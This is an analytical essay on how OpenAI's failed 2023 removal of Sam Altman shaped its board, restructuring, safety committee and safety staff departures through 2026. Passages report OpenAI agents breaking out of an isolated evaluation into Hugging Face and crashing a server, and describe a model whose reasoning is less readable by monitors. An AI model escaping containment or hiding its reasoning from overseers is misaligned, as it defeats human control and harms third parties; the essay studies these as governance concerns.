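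Anthropic's new rule suggests that k is well above zero, since it ties the company's willingness to pause to how close its competitors are. If a different chief executive had made OpenAI less of a threat, Anthropic might have kept its pledge. Companies can also influence each other to be more careful. On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, as ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*. Three days later, Zuckerberg, who faced many of the same commercial pressures, implied that the industry had no need to slow down. This difference suggests that a chief executive still has some choice despite pressure from investors and rivals. But by then all three were reacting to models and accidents that an OpenAI under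 Murati, Shear or Amodei might never have produced.

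## Whether the failed removal strengthened Altman's control

Critics of the failed removal argue that it left Altman with more control over OpenAI. The LessWrong commenter's model of the board's power suggested that he had learned he could survive a dismissal. The board had also lost most of the directors who were willing to vote to dismiss him.

The failed removal certainly made the board less likely to vote to fire Altman again, but it may not have made a second firing less likely to hold. Let w be the chance that the directors would vote to fire him if he defied them, and q the chance that the vote would hold. His risk of losing his job by defying them is then wq. The failed removal lowered w, because three of the four directors who had voted against him left. But q depends on who is voting, and more prominent directors with a better plan might succeed where the old board failed. For example,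 if the old board had w = 0.5 and q = 0.2 (these numbers are invented), the risk was 0.10. A new board with w = 0.1 and q = 0.6 would deter Altman less, because the risk would be 0.06, but if its w were 0.2, the risk would be 0.12 and it would deter him more. Whether the failed removal strengthened Altman's control therefore depends on who replaced the old directors and what powers the new board kept.

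### The board that took him back

The three members of the first new board were Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, who became chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. OpenAI also gave Microsoft a non-voting observer seat. Altman and Brockman had held two of the six seats on the board before the firing, and neither was on the new one.

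Altman was formally weaker when he returned. He had no vote on the board, one of its three directors had just voted to fire him, and two votes were now enough to fire him again. But almost all of his staff had threatened to leave with him, and he told them in his message that day that OpenAI had not lost a single employee.

Microsoft influenced the choice of directors mainly by objecting to candidates. Nadella testified that he had opposed Bing Gordon because of his ties to Amazon, and Diane Greene because of her ties to Google, The American Bazaar reports. Microsoft also suggested 13 or 14 candidates, none of whom joined the initial board. Nadella conceded that he could have done nothing if OpenAI had ignored him. Marc Toberoff, a lawyer for Musk, nevertheless told reporters that a giant for-profit company was "essentially choosing the board members of the nonprofit". Taylor testified that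 the outgoing board had technically appointed the new one, according to Luciano-Adams.

Both descriptions are incomplete. The outgoing directors made the appointments, but Microsoft's job offers made it hard for them to pick someone Nadella refused to work with. He could therefore block candidates but not appoint them. His two known objections were about competitors, not about anyone's views on safety. But he said he had proposed "mostly general business leaders" because he "didn't think the challenge was safety". Taylor and Summers were not AI safety specialists either, though directors in a hurry to calm staff and investors might have chosen such people without Microsoft's advice.

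### A review without a report

Taylor and Summers also formed the committee that oversaw an outside review of the firing. In December 2023 they hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. The following March OpenAI released a summary of the findings. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted that the company did not publish the report itself.

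WilmerHale found that the previous directors had acted within their discretion and had not expected to destabilise the company. It also found that they had moved quickly and had not warned key people, completed a full inquiry or let Altman answer their concerns. The firm concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

That conclusion is much weaker than a finding that he had done nothing wrong. Directors may dismiss a chief executive they no longer trust even if his conduct does not require it. WilmerHale also concluded that the board's statement of 17 November, which accused Altman of not being consistently candid, had accurately given the directors' reasons. The directors therefore believed the charge, whether or not it was true. Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) pointed out that the summary did not explain what caused the loss of trust.

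Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, suspected that the committee had never wanted a real investigation. He cited a *Washington Post* report in which a person WilmerHale had interviewed said that the firm offered no confidential way to share information. The pseudonymous writer Gwern had heard the same, and added in *An OA update* that the inquiry covered only the firing. Neither writer had seen WilmerHale's report. But the committee did have a reason to avoid finding that Altman had to go, because it would then have had to fire him again and face the same staff and the same investor. Gwern also thought Altman had been cautious during the review because he couldn't be sure what it would find. If so, the failed removal gave him more freedom only after restraining him for about three months.

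The board gave Altman his seat back on the day the summary came out. It also appointed three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the delivery company Instacart. Mowshowitz judged Altman "firmly back in control" but noted that the three had no known strong ties to him. He worried more that nobody on the board could check Altman's technical claims. Gwern predicted that loyalists would gradually replace independent directors until Altman had a majority that could survive one or two defections.

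Later appointments fit that prediction poorly. OpenAI (2024) added Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general with a background in cybersecurity, in June. OpenAI then appointed Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on AI safety, after about nine months in which the board had no such specialist. D'Angelo was still on OpenAI's list of directors in mid-2026, and Brockman was not. Simo did take a senior job under Altman, but by then she was no longer on the list. Whether the others would ever vote against him is unknown, because no such vote has become public.

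### From nonprofit control to a public benefit corporation

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. Its business would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The corporation would run OpenAI's operations, and the nonprofit would hold shares and do charitable work in fields such as health care and education. OpenAI gave up part of this plan in May 2025 and said the nonprofit would stay in control. It completed a revised version on 28 October 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, had won 20 concessions.

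The table follows the comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The group campaigned against the original plan and still thinks the outcome goes against OpenAI's mission, though it considers it much better than that plan.

| | November 2023 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the business | Nonprofit, at management level | The corporation | The corporation, except that the nonprofit must approve safety and security decisions |
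| Corporation's directors | Did not exist | No special role for the nonprofit | Nonprofit alone appoints them; it can remove them, and so can a two-thirds shareholder vote |
| AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit to govern | Not mentioned | No separate right for the nonprofit |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2 percent, plus all profits above investors' caps | Reportedly worth 9 to 19 percent | 26 percent, plus a right to more shares if OpenAI's value rises tenfold |
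| Attorneys general | Could oversee the business through the nonprofit | Almost no role | Oversee the nonprofit's remaining powers and the 20 conditions |

OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* presented the result as "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, did keep more control than a 26 percent stake would normally bring. Microsoft owns 27 percent but cannot appoint any directors.

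Shareholders can now dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, a power investors lacked in 2023, though they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation votes against, a dismissal would need about nine tenths of the remaining shares. That would require Microsoft's support, because the other owners hold only 47 percent of the company. The Foundation would then choose the replacements, so investors could punish directors who fired Altman but could not easily install their own. Even so, the risk of dismissal gives directors a personal reason to hesitate before voting against him that Toner and McCauley did not have.

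The Foundation's larger stake is also less of a gain than it seems. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, said that the 2023 terms gave the nonprofit about $6 billion of the first $275 billion OpenAI paid out, or 2.2 percent, Luciano-Adams reports. Anything beyond that would have gone to the nonprofit. If total payouts are V billion dollars, the old terms are worth more to it than the new ones when

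6 + (V − 275) > 0.26V,

or when V exceeds roughly 360. This leaves out the 20 percent annual rise in investors' caps and the claims of later investors, both of which raise the threshold. But with OpenAI valued at $852 billion in spring 2026, the nonprofit may well have given up money as well as authority. Not For Private Gain raises a different worry, that the promise of extra shares for a tenfold rise in value gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed.

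### Powers that are narrower but better defined

The safety committee is the nonprofit's strongest remaining tool. When OpenAI (2024) announced it that May, Altman was one of its four leaders, along with Taylor, D'Angelo and Seligman. It could only make recommendations to the full board. Under the agreements with the attorneys general, it can now stop OpenAI from releasing a model even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair may not sit on the corporation's board. On safety and security, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission, not the cost to shareholders.

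The committee that Kolter chairs can delay a single model, a specific power the old board never had. The old board's only usable threat was to dismiss the chief executive, which put the whole company at risk. Delaying one model risks much less, so the committee can threaten it more than once. Kolter testified in the Musk trial that the committee had formally requested delays twice and that its questions had held up models at other times. He said that management had not pushed back, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). He gave few details, so it is hard to tell whether these were serious disagreements or requests that management would have accepted from anyone.

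The corporation's senior executives must also be available to meet the attorneys general's offices every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice of any transaction that would narrow the nonprofit's rights, and must pay for experts to help them assess it. The corporation also had to adopt OpenAI's charter, including the promise to stop competing with a safer rival, as the principles by which it pursues the mission. That promise is not in its certificate of incorporation, where it would legally bind the corporation.

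All of this relies on the nonprofit's directors acting independently, but nearly all of them also sit on the corporation's board, so they have to supervise decisions that they or their colleagues have just made. The agreements therefore require yearly training on their separate duties and, by October 2026, a second director who, like Kolter, serves only the nonprofit. In September the Foundation chose Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation describes him as a non-voting observer on the corporation's board, so he seems to meet the requirement.

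OpenAI had considered Christiano for a board seat before the firing, and he took one almost three years later. He is hard to describe as an Altman loyalist, since he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that he was not endorsing OpenAI's safety practices and that the industry was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

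Events in the summer of 2026 raised doubts about how much the committee knew. In July, OpenAI agents that were meant to stay isolated during an evaluation broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. These were plainly safety and security decisions, yet Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures. The group also found no public sign that the nonprofit employs anyone to help the committee, whose members are all part-time directors, or has appointed its own chief executive. A committee can veto a release without much staff because somebody has to bring the release to it, but without staff it may not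 hear about a test in time to intervene.

### The verdict in Musk's lawsuit

Musk's lawsuit could have undone some of this. He accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves, and Microsoft of helping them. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that on 18 May 2026 a nine-member jury took less than two hours to find that he had filed his claims too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal.

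The verdict removed a threat to Altman's position but did not settle whether he had betrayed the charity, because a true claim can still fail if it is brought too late. The jury also did not have to decide whether the old directors had been right about Altman, although their testimony on his honesty took up much of the trial. The verdict therefore does not prove that the restructuring was proper or that the board was wrong to fire him.

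### Who runs OpenAI now

Altman remains OpenAI's chief executive and a director of the Foundation, but by August 2026 Brockman was running the company day to day. Brockman oversaw its consumer and business products and its infrastructure, while Altman concentrated on long-term plans and a stock market listing, according to The Verge's *OpenAI's executive exodus has one big winner*. Brockman had taken over much of this work as other executives left, including Lightcap, Simo and the chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser.

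The reporter Hayden Field attributes part of Brockman's rise to the firing, because his resignation that day showed Altman whom he could trust. Before the firing, Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and Murati were generally seen as OpenAI's leaders. Sutskever and Murati, who had given the directors evidence against Altman, have both left, and Altman and Brockman run the company. Field also told The Verge that Altman had "cleaned out the board" and was surrounded by people who would support him. That describes his executives better than his directors, since D'Angelo kept his seat and Field gives no example of a director protecting Altman.

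Outsiders have recently gained some access too. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove findings just because they are unfavourable. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the arrangement but noted that it falls short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged in September. The assessors can inform the safety committee and the public, but under these terms OpenAI still makes the decisions.

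### Cause or sequence

Altman has more practical control in 2026 than he had in October 2023, but the failed removal may not be the reason. The attempt explains a later change only if, without it, the old directors would still have been on the board and would have prevented that change.

They might not have kept their seats for long. Altman wanted Toner off the board that autumn, and Sutskever had at one point supported asking her to leave. Removing her against her will required four of the six votes. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever made three, so Altman also needed D'Angelo or McCauley. This may be why the directors cared so much about the remark about Toner that Altman allegedly attributed to McCauley. If Toner had gone, firing Altman would have required Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley to all vote for it.

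That outcome was not certain. D'Angelo and McCauley could have refused, and the deadlock over new members could have continued into 2024 with Altman still short of a majority. But Altman already had other sources of power before the firing, including the staff's loyalty and Microsoft's influence. Under its 2023 agreement, Microsoft could place 20 engineers at OpenAI, and Nadella acknowledged that one in ten of OpenAI's engineers would then be Microsoft employees. Toner and McCauley were directors when OpenAI signed that deal. Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026) reports that when Toner was asked in November 2026 whether she would vote to fire Altman again, she answered that of course she would.

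The need to raise money explains much of the restructuring. Investors prefer ordinary shares to capped profits in a company that owes them nothing, and Taylor testified that the new corporation could attract a broader range of investment. The same investors would have asked Murati or Shear for the same change, and OpenAI would probably have removed the caps eventually.

Investors' demands are a much weaker explanation for the December 2024 plan to end nonprofit control. OpenAI reached a valuation of $852 billion with the nonprofit still appointing every director, so it could raise enormous sums without that change. The attorneys general, rather than OpenAI's own directors, forced the company to retreat. A board that still included Toner and McCauley would have been much more likely to object before the plan became public. There is perhaps an even chance that they would otherwise have kept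 their seats until then. If so, the failed removal eliminated an internal obstacle to OpenAI's most drastic proposal. It had less effect on the final structure, because the states' power over charities did not depend on who sat on the board.

The failed removal best explains the changes involving people. Because of it, three directors who had been willing to fire Altman left the board, which then had no safety specialist for most of a year. Altman learned which colleagues would stand by him, and Microsoft gained a say in choosing directors that no contract had given it. The attempt probably brought forward his practical control by anywhere from a few months to two years, because without it he would have had to win over the board one seat at a time and might have failed.

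Formally, the Foundation can still replace the corporation's directors, who can presumably replace Altman. If they tried, they would be better known than the old board, and this time two state attorneys general would be watching. The directors would also face many of the same employees, a more valuable company and a chief executive who has already overcome one attempt to remove him.

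## Whether the failed removal led safety staff to leave

About five months after Altman's return, the OpenAI staff who worried most about AGI began to leave, and by the end of 2024 the company had closed both of its long-term safety teams. The timing suggests that the failed removal contributed to the departures, but the researchers who founded Anthropic had also left OpenAI over safety, almost three years before the board fired Altman.

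### Who left, and the reasons they gave

| | Left | Public reason |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, governance researcher | April 2024 | Had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders; the failed removal "sealed the deal" |
| Ilya Sutskever, chief scientist | May 2024 | Left to found his own AI company |
| Jan Leike, co-head of Superalignment | May 2024 | Products came before safety; his team lacked promised resources |
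| Miles Brundage, adviser on AGI readiness | October 2024 | Wanted independence and more freedom to publish |
| Rosie Campbell, AGI readiness team | End of 2024 | OpenAI closed her team, and she saw no similar work there |
| David Robinson, safety transparency lead | Autumn 2026 | The company moved too fast for such a dangerous technology |

Only Kokotajlo cited the failed removal, but he told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that before November 2023 he was already worried about the company's culture and had started to think about leaving. After the board lost its safety-focused members, he said, "There was no turning back." He felt that Altman and Brockman had been consolidating power since then, though he admitted he could not see what went on behind the scenes.

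Leike's complaint also covered time before the firing, since he wrote on 17 May 2024 that safety had taken second place to "shiny products" over "the past years". Sutskever made no such complaint in public. Goldman (2024) noted that Sutskever had seemed to vanish from OpenAI after Altman's return, and he never went back to work in the office.

The silence of people who left before late May 2024 proves little. Hetzner reports that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and that anyone who broke the agreement could lose shares they had already earned. Jacob Hilton, who left in the spring of 2023, said he signed only to keep his shares. Kokotajlo gave up his so that he could speak. Altman said he had not known about the terms, called them embarrassing and promised that OpenAI would not take anyone's shares back.

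### The promise of computing power

Other people have supported Leike's claim about resources. In July 2023 OpenAI promised the Superalignment team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the company never delivered it, citing people familiar with the team's work. According to Quartz, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for the chips used to train and run models, and the team's share of computing power never came close to 20 percent. Tech Brew recounts that *The New Yorker* later put that share at 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

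That percentage is slightly less damning than it looks, because the promise covered four years and the team lasted ten months. If OpenAI had planned to increase the team's share steadily to 20 percent over the four years, it would have reached about 4 percent by the tenth month and averaged about 2 percent until then. But OpenAI closed the team with more than three years of the promise left, so the team never received the larger shares that would have come later.

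It is unclear when the refusals began. Any from the summer of 2023 can't be a result of the failed removal, which happened that November. Later ones might be, because the team needed a powerful advocate to compete with ChatGPT for chips, and it had lost its most senior one. Sutskever, the team's other head, had lost his board seat and stopped coming to the office.

### Kokotajlo's head count

Kokotajlo estimated in August 2024 that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained, a loss of about 47 percent. A month later, Hetzner (2024), in *Sam Altman says it’s relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams*, rounded this to half of the company's AI safety staff. That is a much broader group, because Kokotajlo counted only people who worked on the dangers of future AGI, and many others at OpenAI worked on the safety of its existing products.

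The estimate comes from one critic, Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI four months earlier but still had friends working on AGI safety there. He decided who counted as safety staff, and it is unclear whether his 16 includes anyone hired to replace those who left. However, Goldman names ten of the people who left, including Sutskever, Leike and the co-founder John Schulman. Kokotajlo is an eleventh, so the total of 14 is at least plausible. OpenAI responded by defending its safety record and its scientific approach to risk, but did not offer a different number.

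Nobody seems to have published a comparable count since. OpenAI grew from about 770 employees to 1,700 in the year after the firing. If it hired no new AGI safety staff in that time, their share of the workforce fell from about 4 percent to 1 percent. It likely hired some, so the share probably fell by less.

Kokotajlo doubted that the departures were coordinated and described people "individually giving up". He suspected that many of them shared his view that OpenAI was close to AGI and not ready for it. He also described a chilling effect on research about AGI's risks as the company's communications and lobbying staff gained influence over what researchers could publish. Brundage, who was on much better terms with OpenAI, also said the limits on publishing had become too much for him, which makes this explanation more convincing than it would be from Kokotajlo alone.

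### The teams that closed

After Superalignment ended in May 2024, OpenAI folded its work into other research groups. In October it broke up the AGI readiness team, which studied how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. Brundage, its senior adviser, wrote as he left that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready, and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. Some of the team's projects went to a new mission alignment team under Joshua Achiam. OpenAI disbanded that team too in early 2026 and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

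The Preparedness team, which tracked catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models, lost two leaders in less than a year. OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry to work on AI reasoning in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post the following spring to work on health care at the company. A spokesperson told Obsolete, for its article *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, that OpenAI had put all safety governance under one committee, the Safety Advisory Group, and spread preparedness work across several teams.

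Kokotajlo said that after the Superalignment team closed, some of its staff moved to teams where they could continue similar projects. But a researcher in a product group has to persuade a manager with other priorities to support this work, and there is no longer a team leader who can draw press coverage by resigning in protest, as Leike did.

Campbell testified about these closures to the jury in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. She said OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on products during her time there, and that it would be hard to achieve its mission without the work her team had done. Piedmont Exedra reports that she learned at the end of 2024 that both long-term safety teams would be closed, though OpenAI had already dissolved Superalignment in May 2024. About half of her team left OpenAI instead of taking other jobs there, according to a press report that SarkariForms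 reposted.

Musk's lawyers called Campbell as a witness, but she testified that Musk's own company, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI. She also said that the directors who joined after the firing lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. The failed removal therefore added to her worries, but she stayed for another year and left only when her team closed.

### The dismissals of October 2026

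Some of the departures were involuntary. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports. They had been trying to preserve "monitorability", people's ability to follow a model's reasoning by reading the notes it writes while working on a problem. Such notes had helped investigators reconstruct how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July.

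The dispute over those notes grew with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model. Astra can pass information through some of its layers more than once before it writes anything, so more of its reasoning can be hidden from people. OpenAI's safety report on Astra acknowledged "a substantial decrease" in monitorability, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*. Jakub Pachocki, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The researchers worried more about later models, which might loop information many more times. Balesni helped write a proposal for AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people could not read.

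On 1 September a news site, The Information, described Astra's design, and OpenAI set out to find the source. According to the *Wall Street Journal*'s account, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. They found disappearing Signal messages exchanged with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, on some of the phones. Greenblatt had helped METR, an independent evaluator, investigate the Hugging Face attack. He denies giving The Information anything confidential.

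The three say OpenAI gave each of them a different reason. Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, says the company told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR but didn't say what he had done wrong. Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He says the company had authorised him to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets first. Wang says OpenAI told her the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says she still had access from earlier recruiting work, had asked OpenAI to remove it, and told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive message by mistake.

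OpenAI says an investigation found that all three had broken clear rules on sensitive information. In its statement, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints in full, OpenAI refers to a breach of trust beyond anything in their open letter and says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. She said the company had no problem with Wang's access itself, which makes Wang's dismissal harder to understand.

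Outsiders can't tell why OpenAI fired the three researchers, because it has not said what information it thinks they mishandled. Its silence is consistent with either protecting former employees' privacy or having punished its critics. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Korbak believes he was fired for warning about monitorability, but he is inferring the motive. The three also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to pull back from METR, but it signed an agreement with METR the following month.

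The damage to openness may be harder to reverse. Korbak told the *Journal* that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise concerns. Their letter asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with such groups. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi called those rules a key early test, because OpenAI would claim to welcome open discussion whether or not it did.

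These firings are weak evidence about the effects of November 2023. Balesni and Korbak joined OpenAI after leading an influential 2025 paper on monitorability, so they chose to work there knowing how the board's attempt had ended. OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner closer to the event, in April 2024, over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He also claims that the company was really punishing him for taking security concerns to the board. If he is right, OpenAI's staff had a new reason to distrust its leaders within five months of Altman's return.

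### Departures before the firing

OpenAI also lost many researchers before 2023. Four papers that Brundage co-wrote in 2019 and 2020 had 29 authors from OpenAI, some of whom may be counted twice, and only five still worked there in October 2024. One paper had seven authors. Three of them (Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark) left to start Anthropic, and three more (Sutskever, Brundage and Jeffrey Wu) left in 2024.

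The drop from 29 authors to five in about five years works out to a loss of some 30 percent a year. At that rate, a group of 30 would lose about six people in eight months. Kokotajlo's group lost about 14 in roughly that time, eight more than expected. The comparison is crude because not all the authors worked on safety, and those who left include both the Anthropic group and some of the people who left in 2024. Still, it suggests that ordinary turnover explains a substantial part of the exodus but not all of it.

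Something else must account for the rest, and the failed removal is only one possible cause. Rivals were offering researchers huge sums. People without any safety role were also leaving. Murati, the chief research officer Bob McGrew and the research vice president Barret Zoph all announced their departures on the same day in September 2024. By then only three of OpenAI's 11 founders remained, and one of them, Brockman, was on leave. Rivals have also lost safety researchers without a failed attempt to remove their chief executive. Schulman left Anthropic about six months after joining it, and Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about the dangers of AI.

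Lawfare links the 2024 departures to the firing through distrust of OpenAI's leadership. The directors had said they could not rely on Altman to be candid with them, and Kokotajlo later said he had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders. But this evidence would also fit if the failed removal had caused none of the departures. If Altman's conduct alarmed both the directors, who fired him, and the safety staff, the staff might have left even if the board had never acted.

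The timing still suggests that the failed removal played some role. Staff who disliked how Altman ran the company could hope in 2023 that the board would restrain him. By March 2024 the WilmerHale review was over and Altman was a director again, and Kokotajlo left the next month. The dates alone can't prove that losing this hope led people to leave, but it would explain why people who had been unhappy for years left within months of each other.

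Whether a lasting removal would have been better doesn't depend much on which explanation is right. Departures caused by the board's defeat count towards the harm the failed attempt did (N − F), and those caused by Altman's priorities count towards the good a new leader would have done (L − N). A lasting removal would have avoided both kinds if OpenAI had survived it and the new leader had treated safety staff better.

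### Would a lasting removal have kept them?

Sutskever is the clearest case of the failed removal leading someone to leave. He had voted to fire Altman, so he could hardly resume his role as chief scientist as before. If the firing had held and enough staff had stayed, he would probably have kept both his job and his board seat, at least for a while. A merger with Anthropic might still have driven him out, because he disliked the idea.

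Leike would probably have stayed if a new leader had given his team the computing power it was promised. Even a shrunken OpenAI could have done so. If the team was getting 2 percent of the company's computing power, and OpenAI lost half of its total after the firing, keeping the 20 percent promise would still have given the team 10 percent of the original total, five times what it had. The team would have gained unless OpenAI lost at least nine tenths of its computing power. But a chief executive struggling to keep customers might also have broken the promise, and Murati and Shear gave no sign that week of making it a priority.

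Kokotajlo might have stayed longer, since he had only started to consider leaving. He now says he should have left before the crisis, which suggests that a new chief executive would have had to change a great deal to keep him. Brundage probably would have left anyway. He had signed the letter asking for Altman's return, had spent six years at OpenAI, and wanted more independence than most companies allow. A board that included Toner might have relaxed the limits on publishing, since she had quarreled with Altman over a paper of her own, but Brundage accepted that a company needs some limits.

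Campbell also signed the letter, because she wanted OpenAI to survive and thought Altman's return was the best way to achieve that. She testified that she feared OpenAI's employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Her later disappointment with OpenAI doesn't show that she was wrong about Microsoft.

Robinson's departure came too long after the firing to tell whether the failed removal led to it. He stayed for almost three years, and he cites events of 2026, including the Hugging Face attack.

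All of this assumes that OpenAI would still have had staff and money. More than half of its employees would probably have left if the removal had lasted. If safety staff had left at the same rate, OpenAI would have lost at least 15 of the 30 Kokotajlo counted, about as many as it actually lost. Safety staff had more reason than others to stay under the old board, so fewer of them might have left. But those who did would have gone within weeks, many of them to Microsoft, while several of those who actually left in 2024 joined Anthropic.

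### Inside or outside

Whether the departures made AI less safe depends partly on where people went. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks of resigning, and Schulman followed that August. Lilian Weng, who led work on safety at OpenAI, later joined Murati's Thinking Machines. Knowing how to keep AI under control is useful wherever people build AI, and Leike's new employer may have given him more support. A researcher's move from one developer to another is a much smaller loss to the field than Kokotajlo's head count suggests. The AI researchers Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, who think fears about AGI are overblown, have little reason to consider it a loss at all when staff with those fears leave OpenAI.

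Some of those who left did things that would have been hard to do as employees. Kokotajlo helped expose OpenAI's exit agreements by refusing to sign his, and the company then said it would not enforce them. He and another former employee, William Saunders, also challenged OpenAI's objections to SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI, though the governor vetoed the bill. Campbell could tell a jury what had happened to her team.

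But OpenAI still builds some of the most capable models, and no outsider can delay a launch or notice a problem during training. Brundage told his colleagues as he left that the company needed employees who cared about the mission and were willing to speak up. He thought people overestimated the downsides of speaking up. Kokotajlo pointed to a problem with relying on such employees: the majority shapes which views count as reasonable inside a company. Each cautious person who leaves therefore makes it harder for the others to be heard and gives them another reason to go.

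Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its models, struggled with the same choice in 2026. He wrote that he should have stayed to fight for a change in OpenAI's thinking, but that the pace of work made this nearly impossible, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators, monitoring its models more closely during training, and pausing or holding back models when necessary, as Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports. Its pauses that summer and autumn support the last claim, although several of them followed accidents.

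OpenAI also replaced some of the expertise it had lost by hiring Balesni and Korbak, two leading researchers on monitorability, who influenced its work until it fired them. The company therefore still had internal critics after the 2024 departures, but it had lost senior ones, above all Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, and Leike, who had his own team and could hold the company to a public promise. A newly hired researcher can see the same danger but has far less power to make anyone act on it. The failed removal probably explains Sutskever's departure and hastened a few others, but most of the rest had reasons to leave that predated the firing or arose well after it.

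## Whether the failed removal discredited safety-minded governance

Commentators who said in 2023 that the firing had discredited "AI safety" were talking about several reputations at once. Effective altruists could lose influence in companies and governments. Founders and investors could stop giving power to boards that put a mission above profit. Voters and officials could stop taking the dangers of AI seriously. Any of these could happen without the others. A senator, for example, may think the directors bungled the firing and still want strict rules for AI developers.

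### People linked to effective altruism

Critics ridiculed the directors. The technology journalist Kara Swisher wrote, "A clod of a board stays consistent to its cloddery." Marcus quotes this line in *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board* and thinks later evidence has proved her wrong. Khosla, an investor in OpenAI, blamed effective altruism. Toner was one of the lesser-known directors, so many people first heard of her through this coverage. In the podcast *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation*, the host recalls having the impression that she was a "techno pessimist" or a "maniacal power seeker" before meeting her and hearing her side. *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks*, a set of notes on that interview, blames "enemy action" for much of this image, but hostile coverage could also have spread without anyone organising it.

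Toner's recent views don't fit the image well. On The Verge's podcast *Decoder* in November 2026, she criticised people in AI safety who call some capabilities too dangerous to let spread, for underestimating how well society adapts. As an example, she said hundreds of thousands of Americans have the training to make biological weapons, yet there are few attacks, Infobae reports. In a September radio interview, she put her worry about current AI systems at about four out of ten, according to WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026).

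Wei Dai's criticism from within the movement is harder to answer, because it concerned how effective altruists had behaved towards Altman. He was unsure whether they should get better at politics or play less politics and stick to their principles, and acknowledged that they might have done as well as anyone could from a weak position. The trial supported the directors' distrust of Altman but did little to answer the complaint that they had attacked without warning.

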